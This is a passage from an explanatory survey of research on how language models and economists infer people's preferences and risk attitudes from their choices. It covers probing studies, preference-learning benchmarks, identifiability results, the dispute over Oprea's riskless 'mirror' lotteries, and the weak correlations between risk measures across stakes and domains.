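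The researchers looked for each model's beliefs about the user, meaning the probabilities it assigned to the user's possible weights on each feature. They trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate information from a model's internal activations. The probes began to detect these beliefs in the middle of the network, from about layer 15 to layer 25 of 42. The researchers then scored how closely the probes' results matched the Bayesian assistant's beliefs. A perfect match scored zero, and giving every weight the same probability scored about 0.66. After four rounds, the best score was 0.25 for the Bayesian-taught model and 0.40 for the one trained on correct answers. The probes found very little in the untrained model.

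A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tried changing the model's beliefs. To create a belief such as "this user likes low prices", they averaged the model's activations over the 500 training examples in which the Bayesian assistant held that belief most strongly. They mixed this average into the activations while the model processed a new conversation, and checked whether its recommendation changed in exactly the cases where the Bayesian assistant's would have.

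The Bayesian-taught model responded correctly 77% of the time, with both kinds of case weighted equally. Random changes of the same size barely affected its answers. The model trained on correct answers scored 52%, close to chance. However, the researchers chose the layers and positions that worked best for the Bayesian-taught model, so the model trained on correct answers may use its beliefs at other layers or positions.

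Even for the Bayesian-taught model, there is only partial evidence that beliefs drive the recommendations. Changing a single layer at a single position had no effect, so the researchers had to alter eight layers across 33 positions at once. In the upper layers, the probes could still detect the belief, but changing it no longer affected the recommendation.

Swapping beliefs between the two trained models gave a similarly mixed result. Using the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs raised the other model's score from 52% to 61%, still short of the 77% that the Bayesian-taught model scored with its own beliefs. Using the other model's beliefs lowered the Bayesian-taught model's score to 61%.

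The rest of the gap seems to come from how each model uses its information about the user. When a program calculated recommendations from the decoded beliefs, agreement with the Bayesian assistant rose by only two percentage points for the Bayesian-taught model, to 86%, but by nine for the model trained on correct answers, to 78%. The second model had information about the user that its recommendations didn't fully reflect. The untrained Gemma had the same problem when it could rate preferences better than it could use them in its recommendations.

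The Bayesian-taught model may go back over the whole history each time it makes a recommendation, rather than update one round at a time. Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted which earlier parts of the conversation the model could draw on. When they forced it to pass information along from one round to the next, agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When they let it gather all the evidence at the end, agreement fell only to 68%. This is weak evidence, because both restrictions reduced agreement. An exact Bayesian would reach the same posterior either way, because the order of the choices doesn't matter.

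### Knowing the user and predicting the next choice

Other tests also show that a model can learn about a person without making better predictions about them. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw a new user's ratings of 50 films, one at a time. The prompt described four types of film-goer by their average rating for each film. The models had to say which type the user was and predict the user's rating of another film. They saw no titles or genres, so they could rely only on the ratings.

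The table shows how far the models' probabilities were from the correct Bayesian ones. A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap.

| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 47 | 66 |

The larger models were better at identifying the type of user but worse at giving probabilities for the rating. The comparison with the Bayesian calculation is slightly unfair, because the calculation used the full spread of ratings for each type and the models received only averages. But the small models also received only averages, so this doesn't explain why the larger ones did worse. The larger models may have been overconfident. If a type of user gives a film three, four or five stars about equally often, a model that puts nearly all its probability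 on four stars will be far from the right probabilities even though its average prediction is good. The error in the average prediction did generally fall or level off as the models received more ratings.

A simpler test in the same benchmark shows overconfidence more directly. The models received a series of coin flips and estimated the probability that the next flip would be heads. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the right answer after 8 heads in 10 flips is 9/12, or 75%. Small models tended to stay too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. An AI adviser that made the larger models' error would be too sure that a client who made four safe choices out of five was cautious.

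Results with real choices vary by subject matter. *Agentic-Priors* compared a language model that had a user's earlier choices in its prompt with a learner that updated explicitly by Bayes' rule. As choices arrived one at a time, the language model fell further behind the Bayesian learner, by up to 17 percentage points, on four datasets, including those on cars and beer. On the other datasets, it improved about as fast as the Bayesian learner but started lower.

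### Newer models and longer memories

The models in the flight task date from 2024 and early 2025, and none was trained to reason at length before answering, which could matter a great deal. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models four buttons. One lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player had to identify the unusual one after between 2 and 15 presses. This task involves no user or preferences, but it also requires adding up evidence that arrives a little at a time.

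Models using extended reasoning were about 40 percentage points more accurate with 15 presses than with two. Models that answered straight away gained only about 3 points, and those that wrote a short chain of reasoning gained about 11. When GPT-5 answered after 15 presses without extended reasoning, the button it chose had on average a 52% chance of being the right one, given what it had seen. With extended reasoning, the average was 80%.

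Given these results, the plateau in the flight task may not apply to current reasoning models. The results are also consistent with the failure of step-by-step prompting in that task, since asking a small model to think aloud is very different from training a large one to reason. Claude Opus 4.5, which reasoned at length in Ellis and Huang's experiment, also kept improving slightly after the first two choices.

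Results are less encouraging when the model has to carry what it learned from one conversation to the next. Yang, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations*, built a simulated shop with about 71,000 real products. In the main test, the same customer comes back ten times and wants a different kind of product each time, such as hair gel and then packaged rice. The model can ask questions before making a recommendation, and the customer then comments on it. The prompt includes the record of all earlier visits.

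A later version of the paper tests GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All three beat simple rules such as recommending the most popular product, but none made better recommendations on later visits than on the first. In further experiments with the older GPT-4o, the researchers tried summaries of past visits, more precise feedback and instructions to plan ahead. None of these made a significant difference, nor did switching to new customers or keeping the type of product the same.

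One possible explanation is that someone's choice of hair gel reveals nothing about their taste in rice. To check this, the researchers ran each visit five times with GPT-5.4, kept a run in which the model had asked about something important to the customer, and used that run as the history for the next visit. With these histories, recommendations improved from visit to visit, and the model needed fewer questions. Selecting runs this way would improve the results at every visit, so it doesn't easily explain why later visits went better than earlier ones. The conversations could therefore have contained useful information about the customer, but without this selection the models either didn't ask for it or didn't use it.

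This is compatible with the results from the reasoning models, because the evidence and the question in the button task were about the same thing, while in the shop the model had to infer that a customer who wanted sustainable garden lights might also want sustainable rice. The prompt also told the models to ask as few questions as they needed and to answer in a single line without explanation, which may have led to them reasoning less about the customer's general preferences. The customers were also language models playing a character, whose tastes may be more or less consistent than a real person's.

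A longer history can also mislead if a customer's preferences change. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 4,245 multiple-choice questions about users, some of whose preferences had changed. Every model did worse on the changed preferences, by 2.7 percentage points on average. When the models were wrong, they chose the user's old preference 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among the four wrong answers. The difference is small, but all 25 models showed it, and OpenAI's models that reasoned before answering made this mistake almost as often as those that didn't. Overall accuracy was also low, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

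## When choices do not express what the person wants

The simulated customers in the budget experiments always know the odds and never make mistakes, so their choices show exactly what they want. Real clients' choices also depend on their beliefs about the options and any mistakes they make. An adviser can therefore infer preferences that fit every past choice and still give bad advice.

### A misread probability that looks like caution

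Suppose Ana, whose rho is 0.2, thinks the investment paying 100 dollars or nothing has a 36.5% chance of success, when the true chance is 50%. She values it at 100 × 0.365^1.25, or about 28 dollars, so she takes the sure 35 dollars. Ben, who knows the true odds and has a rho of 0.45, also values it at about 28 dollars. An adviser who assumes Ana knows the odds will conclude that her rho is 0.45 too. If she misreads the odds the same way every time, her answers about other prizes at those odds will fit the same wrong estimate, because certainty equivalents in this model scale with the payoffs.

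The adviser would now predict Ana's choices perfectly and recommend the sure 35 dollars. If she knew the odds, she would value the investment at 42, so the advice costs her 7 dollars. The adviser could detect its error by asking her about a gamble whose odds she reads correctly. Given a choice between an 80% chance of 100 dollars and a sure 70, Ana would take the gamble and Ben would take the 70.

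Disappointment aversion is harder to tell apart from a false belief. A person with a beta of zero might believe that luck runs against them, so that whichever asset they hold less of will pay 60% of the time. They would then make the same budget choices at every price as someone with the same rho and a beta of 0.5, which gives the worse outcome a weight of 0.6. The adviser should respect the weights if they are a matter of taste, but explain that the odds are even if they come from superstition. At prices of 2 and 6 dollars and a rho of 0.45, going along with the superstition would cost the person about 4%.

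One remedy is to ask about beliefs separately, since the same choice can follow from different preferences combined with different beliefs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) does this with language models that make medical diagnoses, asking each model both to choose a diagnosis and to give the probability that the patient has the condition. An adviser could likewise ask Ana how often she thinks the investment succeeds.

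### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. They assume that an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so the difficulty can't come from a shortage of data.

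A person's behaviour fits any reward function, or description of what they want, because we can always define a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed actions. An AI that picks one of these reward functions and maximises it could do at least half as badly as the worst case.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that it doesn't help here. Suppose Ben mostly takes sure amounts but sometimes slips. Four explanations fit everything he does:

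| What Ben wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| More money, with less value on each extra dollar | Fairly well, with some mistakes |
| Exactly what he does, slips included | Perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed habit |
| The opposite of what he does | By always picking what he wants least |

Most of us would believe the first explanation, but the other three are probably simpler. Any explanation has to reproduce Ben's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for that behaviour. The last three add little more than a few short instructions to that program, while the first also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes. Worse, if we reverse both parts of the first explanation, so that Ben wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, we get another explanation of about the same length.

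The argument about simplicity is partly informal. Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could contrive a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this won't happen in any reasonable language, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

The logit rule for choice noise has the same ambiguity. If Ana and Ben have opposite preferences between two options, and Ana picks the one she likes less 70% of the time while Ben picks the one he prefers 70% of the time, they behave identically. Economists avoid this by assuming that people choose what they prefer more often than not, but they can't tell from the choices whether this is true.

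### What a few assumptions restore, and what they cost

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the inference is hopeless. They point out that people often agree when they judge others to be irrational, so they must share some assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. These assumptions can be modest. Suppose we assume only that Ben prefers more money to less, and we repeatedly offer him a choice between $35 and $30. If he nearly always takes the $35, we can rule out that he always picks what he wants least.

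An observer who makes stronger assumptions can estimate particular biases along with the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that does this for short-sighted planning and for putting too much weight on the present. They also cite its finding that an observer who allows only for random errors draws the wrong conclusions when a person repeats the same mistake. For example, each time Ana misreads the odds and plays safe, an adviser who allows only for random errors becomes more confident that she is cautious.

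Choices alone can't confirm an adviser's assumptions, so the adviser may never find out when they are wrong. An adviser who assumed that clients usually underestimate their chances would give Ana good advice, but would mistake Ben's real caution for a misunderstanding and push him into risks he doesn't want. Testing people on questions with a right answer helps only if they make similar mistakes on the questions that matter, and someone who can tell 35 dollars from 30 may still misjudge a pension.

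### Separating inattention from caution

Belzil and Jagelka (2024) use assumptions of this kind in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*. Their data come from 1,224 Canadian high-school seniors, who each made 55 choices between gambles with real money at stake.

In Belzil and Jagelka's model, a student first decides whether a question is worth the effort, depending on how hard it is and how much is at stake. If it is, the student picks the gamble with the higher expected utility, using a rho that varies a little from one choice to the next ("cognitive noise"). Otherwise, the student picks at random. The estimator can then give less weight to choices that students probably made without thinking.

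Random choices pull the average number of safe choices toward half the list. Suppose someone would make two safe choices in a list of ten if they paid attention, but picks at random on half the rows. On average they will make 3.5 safe choices and look more cautious than they are. Someone who would make eight will average 6.5 and look bolder than they are.

Some of the students' questions used simple lists like Holt and Laury's, and others used a harder design. The median student was 30% more likely to make enough effort on the simple lists. Whether a student's rho was above or below the point of indifference accounted for 75% of the variation between students' choices on those lists, but only 20% on the harder questions. Ignoring effort hardly changed the estimates of risk aversion from the simple lists, but it biased those from the harder questions by about 50% for the median student.

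Allowing for effort also mattered more than where the remaining noise was added. Once Belzil and Jagelka included effort, adding noise to utility gave the same distribution of risk aversion as adding it to rho, despite the theoretical problems with adding it to utility. Their estimates also predicted the students' choices in a separate set of tasks with several gambles to choose from, which is some evidence that the estimates reflect something real about the students.

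But the correction works only if people who aren't paying attention choose at random. A tired client who always ticks the sure amount because it is easier to understand would still look risk averse. Errors like these can affect people's savings. Belzil and Jagelka note that Dutch law now requires pension funds to measure their members' risk attitudes quantitatively.

### Risk attitudes where there is no risk

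Another way to find out how much apparent caution is error is to remove the risk and see how much caution remains. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) showed people sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held 25 dollars each and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, the participant would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, the participant would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which in this set is a guaranteed 22.50 dollars. Valuing this mirror at anything other than 22.50 dollars is a mistake, whatever the person's rho or beta.

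The 184 people in the main experiment valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors by choosing between each one and a list of alternatives. With the lotteries, they showed the well-known fourfold pattern, undervaluing likely gains and overvaluing unlikely ones, and doing the reverse with losses. Economists usually explain this as people giving small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. But with the mirrors, the pattern was about 97% as strong, and loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, was about 80% as strong.

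People who showed these patterns strongly with lotteries also tended to show them strongly with mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea classified 82% of participants as showing the patterns even without risk, and 14% as showing them only with risk. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk is a mistake people make when something is hard to value, and that policy shouldn't treat it as a preference.

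Such mistakes could mislead an adviser. Suppose someone finds the boxes confusing and moves every answer a quarter of the way from the correct value towards 12.50 dollars, the middle of the range. They would value a set with 90 full boxes at 20 dollars and a set with 10 full boxes at 5 dollars. If these were answers about lotteries, the first would imply a rho of 0.53, which is more cautious than Ben, and the second a rho of -0.43, which is strongly risk-seeking, even though both answers come from the same shift towards the middle.

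### The dispute over the mirrors

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and attributed the original results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions about the instructions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries in line with the fourfold pattern.

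Simonsohn adds to this case on the blog Data Colada. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave answers that made no sense, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it. In earlier studies, about 3% did. Careless answers also tend to fall near the middle of a list, which alone produces the fourfold pattern. People who are careless with lotteries are likely to be careless with mirrors too, which could explain the correlation between the two.

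Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no errors on those questions, the mean valuation of mirrors still departed from the correct value in the direction of the fourfold pattern and loss aversion, and the correlation with lotteries was about as strong as before. Oprea adds that the questions were meant to teach the rules, and that error rates fell sharply as participants worked through them. Someone who got one question wrong early on may therefore have understood the rules by the time they finished.

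Both descriptions of the error-free group can be true, because many of them valued mirrors correctly while a substantial minority made mistakes, mostly in one direction. Simpler, binary choices should help settle how much of this is carelessness, because random answers to them push the results towards an even split instead of the fourfold pattern. So far the evidence conflicts. According to Simonsohn, an experiment by Wu found that people treat lotteries and mirrors quite differently in binary choices, while Oprea cites one by Vieider that found almost no difference.

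For an adviser, the two sides disagree less than it seems. Both accept that a confusing task can make people appear to have risk attitudes they don't have. They disagree about how much this happened in earlier, clearer experiments, and so about how far to trust a client's answer to a plain question. The high rate of senseless answers in Oprea's data is a good reason not to assume that ordinary binary choices are equally unreliable.

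Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, disputes only the interpretation of the data. Prospect theory, the best-known account of these patterns, was never meant to describe rational choice. Kahneman and Tversky derived it from general features of perception, so finding the same patterns when no risk is involved supports the theory. Wakker also thinks the theory can help correct choices, and cites earlier work that estimated people's "true tastes" by removing probability weighting and loss aversion from their answers.

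Complexity could also be something people dislike, which would make avoiding it a preference and not a mistake. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, work out when a person's choices fit the formula

V = expected utility - cost of complexity

where the cost depends on the probabilities or the number of possible outcomes, but not on the prizes. A sure amount has no such cost. Someone who is risk-neutral but finds any two-outcome gamble 5 dollars less attractive for being complicated would value an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing at 45, and appear to have a rho of 0.13. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) describes complexity aversion as a cognitive component of risk aversion. If the person mainly dislikes the work of evaluating a gamble, an adviser who does that work removes the reason for avoiding it, and should recommend more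 risk than the person used to take alone.

### Language models expect people to be rational

A language model can also misread choices by assuming that people are more rational than they are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, all from 2024 or earlier. The models predicted which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems.

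When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the higher average payoff, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. Reasoning raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices from 0.48 to 0.61, but it brought the predictions much closer to the rule. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to what humans had done.

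The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 overstates the problem somewhat. GPT-4o gave one answer per problem, while the human figure was the share of people choosing each gamble, and a share such as 60% can't match an all-or-nothing rule as closely as a single answer can. The rule also treats risk aversion as irrational, but Ben may be acting sensibly, given his rho, when he turns down a gamble with a higher average payoff. So some of what Liu and colleagues call overestimating rationality is underestimating how much people dislike risk.

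They also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The models ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For instance, taking that sweet alone over two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's ranking at 0.97, and at 0.87 when the items were electric shocks instead of sweets.

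People make these inferences as if others choose rationally, even though they don't always do so themselves. GPT-4o made similar inferences, so it might seem perceptive to users while making the same mistake a human adviser would make about Ana, assuming that she played safe because she wanted to. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers tested GPT-4o in April and May 2024, using choices between sweets that involved no risk.

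Later studies mostly find the same tendency when models imitate people, although it doesn't always make their predictions worse. Two tested digital twins, which are language models that answer as a particular person after reading information about that person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins were more likely than people to give the textbook answer, even when they had extensive data on each person, including answers to cognitive tests. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found twins closer to the ideal rational chooser of economics than to real people. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models told to act like humans mostly failed to reproduce how mental load affects people's biases, unless the prompt mentioned the biases.

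Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained further to suit human preferences. The base models were much better at predicting people in repeated bargaining and other games, where people retaliate and return favours, but the further-trained models were better at predicting choices between lotteries. A model that advises on risk may therefore reasonably start by assuming that people are fairly rational, as long as it can drop that assumption for a client who isn't. Claude Opus 4.5's lower accuracy for people with Allais reversals suggests that dropping it can be difficult.

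### Copy, correct or ask

In the earlier example, Ben made a dominated purchase of 8 units of the cheap asset at 2.50 dollars each and 16 of the expensive one at 5 dollars each. If he regularly makes purchases like this, a recommender could copy the pattern, correct it, or ask him about it.

The case for correcting a mistake is strongest when everybody knows the odds. With even odds, Ben would be better off with 28 units of the cheap asset and 6 of the expensive one. Copying his mistake gives him nothing he wants, but a system may learn to do this if its training rewards predicting his next choice. GPT-4 partly copied such mistakes in the study by Kim and colleagues.

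The case for copying Ben's choice is that the adviser may be mistaken. Outside a laboratory, nobody announces that two states are equally likely. Ben's purchase would be exactly right for someone with his rho who thought the expensive asset had a 73% chance of paying, and he may know something about it that the adviser doesn't. The table shows the certainty equivalent of each recommendation for him, in dollars.

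| Recommendation | If the odds are even | If the expensive asset pays 73% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy: 8 cheap, 16 expensive | 11.7 | 13.6 |
| Correct: 28 cheap, 6 expensive | 15.2 | 10.5 |

The wrong recommendation costs Ben about 23% in either case. If the adviser thinks both cases are equally likely, finding out which is true would be worth about 1.50 dollars to Ben, so one short question is probably worth his time. Asking is much less useful when the possible answers lead to similar advice. For example, Ben may have meant to spend 80 dollars on the cheap asset and 20 on the expensive one, but entered the amounts the wrong way round. He would then have wanted 32 units of the cheap asset and 4 of the expensive one, but at his usual rho that portfolio is only about 1% worse for him than 28 and 6.

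Asking Ben about his choice has its own problems. He might sincerely report a 73% chance when the real chance is 50%, and the adviser would still have to decide whether to believe him. He might also invent a reason for a choice he made by mistake. Showing him the alternative and what it would pay in each state would help him judge the difference for himself.

Some people may also prefer a dominated option because it is simple. Dong and Mononen cite a study by Goodman and Puri that found real demand for simple two-outcome bets even when cheaper and better alternatives were available. If a buyer didn't notice the alternative, the adviser should point it out. If the buyer noticed it but found it too hard to understand, recommending it may not help much if they still can't understand it.

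It is less clear what to do about choices that break a theory's rules without being dominated. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which rules they wanted their own choices to follow. One rule, which 82% of participants wanted to follow, was that if two gambles share a part, replacing that part with the same thing in both shouldn't change which gamble is better. Disappointment aversion can violate this rule, so some people whose choices show a positive beta may not want advice that preserves that aversion. An adviser can't identify these people from their past choices, but could show each person a pair of choices that breaks the rule and ask which one they would change, if either.

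## Applying an inferred risk attitude to other stakes, domains and times

In the budget experiments, a model was given some budget choices and asked about new ones of the same kind. A client may make a few small lottery choices and then want advice on a pension. A rho that predicts the next lottery choice well can still be wrong for the pension, where the amounts are larger, the decision looks different and the result may be decades away.

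### What Ben counts as the outcome

With a rho of 0.45, Ben values an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing at about 28 dollars. That calculation applies the utility function to the prize alone, while many economic models apply it to the person's total wealth. If Ben has 10,000 dollars and sees the gamble as an even chance of ending up with 10,100 or 10,000, the same rho gives a value of 49.94 dollars, six cents below the average payoff.

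An adviser has to work backwards from the 28 dollars to rho, and the answer depends on what Ben counts. The table gives the rho that explains his choice in three cases. It also lists two predictions from each rho: how much he would value an even chance of 1,000 dollars or nothing, and what guaranteed pension he would find as good as an even chance of 50,000 or 20,000 dollars a year.

| What Ben counts | rho | Value of the 1,000-or-nothing gamble | Equivalent guaranteed pension |
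|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prize | 0.45 | 284 | 33,500 |
| The prize and 100 dollars in his pocket | 2.7 | 49 | 26,900 |
| The prize and 10,000 dollars of savings | 200 | 35 | 20,100 |

All three rows fit the original choice equally well. But in the first row Ben would give up 1,500 dollars a year of average income for a guaranteed pension, and in the last he would give up nearly 15,000. Asking him about the 1,000-dollar gamble would help choose between the rows, since hardly anybody would sell it for 35 dollars.

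### Rabin's theorem

Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that the problem in the last row arises whichever utility formula is used. Suppose a risk-averse person follows expected utility over total wealth and would turn down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110, however rich they were. Then they must also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or gaining any amount, no matter how large.

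The proof needs only a utility curve that never gets steeper as wealth grows. If losing 100 dollars lowers utility by one unit, gaining 110 dollars adds at most one unit, because the person refuses the bet. They would refuse it again when 110 dollars richer, so the next 110 dollars add at most 10/11 of a unit, the next 110 at most 10/11 of that, and so on. The total gain never exceeds 11 units. Losing 200 dollars lowers utility by at least two units, and each further 200 lowers it by at least 10% more than the 200 before. Losing 1,000 dollars therefore lowers utility by at least 12.2 units, more than any gain could add.

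The result is strange even if the person would refuse only until they were 10,000 dollars richer. A dollar beyond that point would be worth less than 1/5,000 as much to them as a dollar today.

One reply is that people don't think about total wealth when they consider a small bet. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) attributes to Cox and Sadiraj the argument that Rabin's problem affects expected utility of wealth but not of income. This defends the first row of the table, but the adviser must still guess what Ben would treat as income in a pension. It could be the value of the fund when he retires, this year's gain or the monthly payment, and the same rho gives different advice for each.

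Another reply is to replace expected utility with a theory such as disappointment aversion. Someone with 10,000 dollars, a rho of 0.45 and a beta of 0.12 would refuse to risk 100 dollars to win 110, but would risk 1,000 to win about 1,180, which seems reasonable. However, Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments like Rabin's apply to non-expected-utility theories in general. One reason they apply to disappointment aversion is that people already face other risks. If Carla's income next year could vary by thousands of dollars, a 100-dollar bet would rarely decide whether she ends up disappointed, so her beta would hardly make her more cautious about it.

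### Raising the stakes

Holt and Laury tested how people respond to larger amounts by multiplying every payoff in their list of ten choices by 20, 50 or 90. At 90 times, the safer gamble paid $180 or $144 and the riskier one $346.50 or $9. If rho were constant and only the prize counted, the number of safe choices wouldn't change.

| Payoffs | People facing real payoffs | Safe choices, real payoffs | Safe choices, hypothetical payoffs |
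|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 212 | 5.2 | – |
| 20 times | 150 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 times | 19 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 times | 18 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

With real money, people became more cautious as the payoffs grew. Five safe choices fit Ana's rho of 0.2, while seven imply a rho between 0.68 and 0.97, higher than Ben's. Six of the 18 people at the highest level chose the safer gamble in every row except the last, where the other option was a certain 346.50 dollars. When the payoffs returned to their original size, the average number of safe choices fell back to between 5.3 and 5.5. The averages at the two highest levels are imprecise because only 37 people faced those payoffs.

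Raising hypothetical payoffs made almost no difference to how cautious people were. Of the 93 people who made both real and hypothetical choices at 20 times the original payoffs, 44 were more cautious with real money and seven were less cautious. An adviser that asks a client to imagine winning thousands may therefore learn how cautious the client is with a few dollars.

At higher payoffs, people were much less cautious than they would have been if they had treated small gambles as changes in their total wealth. Holt and Laury tried a formula in which a risk of a given size in dollars always bothers a person equally, which is close to what happens when a person takes 10,000 dollars of savings into account. When fitted to the choices at the original payoffs, the formula predicted nine safe choices at 20 times those payoffs, but people made 6.0 on average.

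They then fitted a curve that lets rho rise with the payoff. The estimates imply a rho of about 0.3 at 2 dollars, 0.6 at 40 and 1.2 at 180. The curve matches most of the averages well and is a good summary of behaviour up to a few hundred dollars. Extending it to 10,000 dollars would give a rho of about 18, so it is a poor guide to decisions about a pension.

Insurance records cover larger amounts. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* examines over 100,000 households with flood insurance, each of which chose both a deductible (the part of a loss the household pays itself) and a limit on the total payout. Under standard expected utility, the deductibles imply a median relative risk aversion (rho) of 108, and the limits imply a median of at least 112. The two estimates are close, but someone with a rho of 108 would refuse a coin flip between losing 0.65% of their wealth and gaining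 any amount, however large. Many of these households may have overestimated the chance of a flood, which would make them look more risk-averse than they are in both choices.

The client who takes the most risk with small sums may not be the one who takes the most with large sums. In *Different Contexts*, Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) studied households' choices of three property deductibles and two liability limits. The ranking of households by risk aversion was stable across decisions with stakes of the same magnitude, but not across decisions with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this.

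### Different tasks, different rankings

Even with similar sums, a person's measured risk attitude depends heavily on the method used. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures over a day. Some were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or inflating a simulated balloon that might burst. Others asked people to describe their willingness to take risks, or to report risky habits such as smoking and gambling.

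The average correlation between two behavioural tasks was only 0.08, and between a behavioural task and a self-description only 0.06. Averaging people's ranks across the behavioural tasks gave a result almost like the average of random rankings. Self-descriptions agreed better with each other, at 0.20, and shared a general factor with the reported habits, but that factor explained little or none of the behaviour in the tasks. Choices between different kinds of lotteries did share a smaller factor, as we would expect if choices carry over to similar choices but not much further.

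*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a larger review, found somewhat more agreement. It combined data on 358 measures and 579,114 people, and found an average correlation of 0.17 between measures. The average correlation was 0.41 between two self-descriptions and 0.20 between two behavioural tasks, but only about 0.1 or less between measures of different types.

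Choices about workplace benefits give a better idea of what happens when decisions matter. *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) studied 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa. Each chose health, drug, dental, and short- and long-term disability insurance, and decided how much of their retirement contributions to put into nearly risk-free funds. Most of the insurance options or their prices were new that year, so few employees could keep an old choice out of habit. The decisions also involved broadly similar amounts of additional risk.

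For some of these correlations, the last column of the table gives the chance that someone who is more cautious than most people on one measure is also more cautious than most on the other, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Pair | Source | Correlation | Chance of being cautious on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability insurance | Einav and colleagues | 0.77 | 78% |
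| Health and drug insurance | Einav and colleagues | 0.55 | 69% |
| Health and short-term disability insurance | Einav and colleagues | 0.29 | 59% |
| Two measures of any type | Bagaïni and colleagues | 0.17 | 55% |
| Two behavioural tasks | Frey and colleagues | 0.08 | 53% |
| Health insurance and retirement investments | Einav and colleagues | 0.06 | 52% |

*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a rule of thumb that two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or higher. Only two pairs in the table reach 0.5, and both are pairs of very similar insurance decisions.

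Einav and colleagues found that an employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as a detailed set of personal characteristics did. A client's choice of health insurance can therefore help an adviser suggest disability cover. It barely helps predict how the client invests for retirement, although the link was a little stronger for employees who had higher wages and for those who rebalanced their investments.

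These correlations show only whether a person is more or less cautious than their colleagues. Advice also depends on how cautious they are in absolute terms, which is harder to carry over from one decision to another. Einav and colleagues cite a study by Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum that compared three similar deductible choices in car and home insurance and rejected the hypothesis that people were equally risk averse in all three. When Einav and colleagues let the general level of risk aversion differ between the six decisions, but kept each employee's position relative to others fixed, one risk attitude could explain the choices of just over 30% of employees.

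### How much of the disagreement is noise

Two noisy measures can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error.

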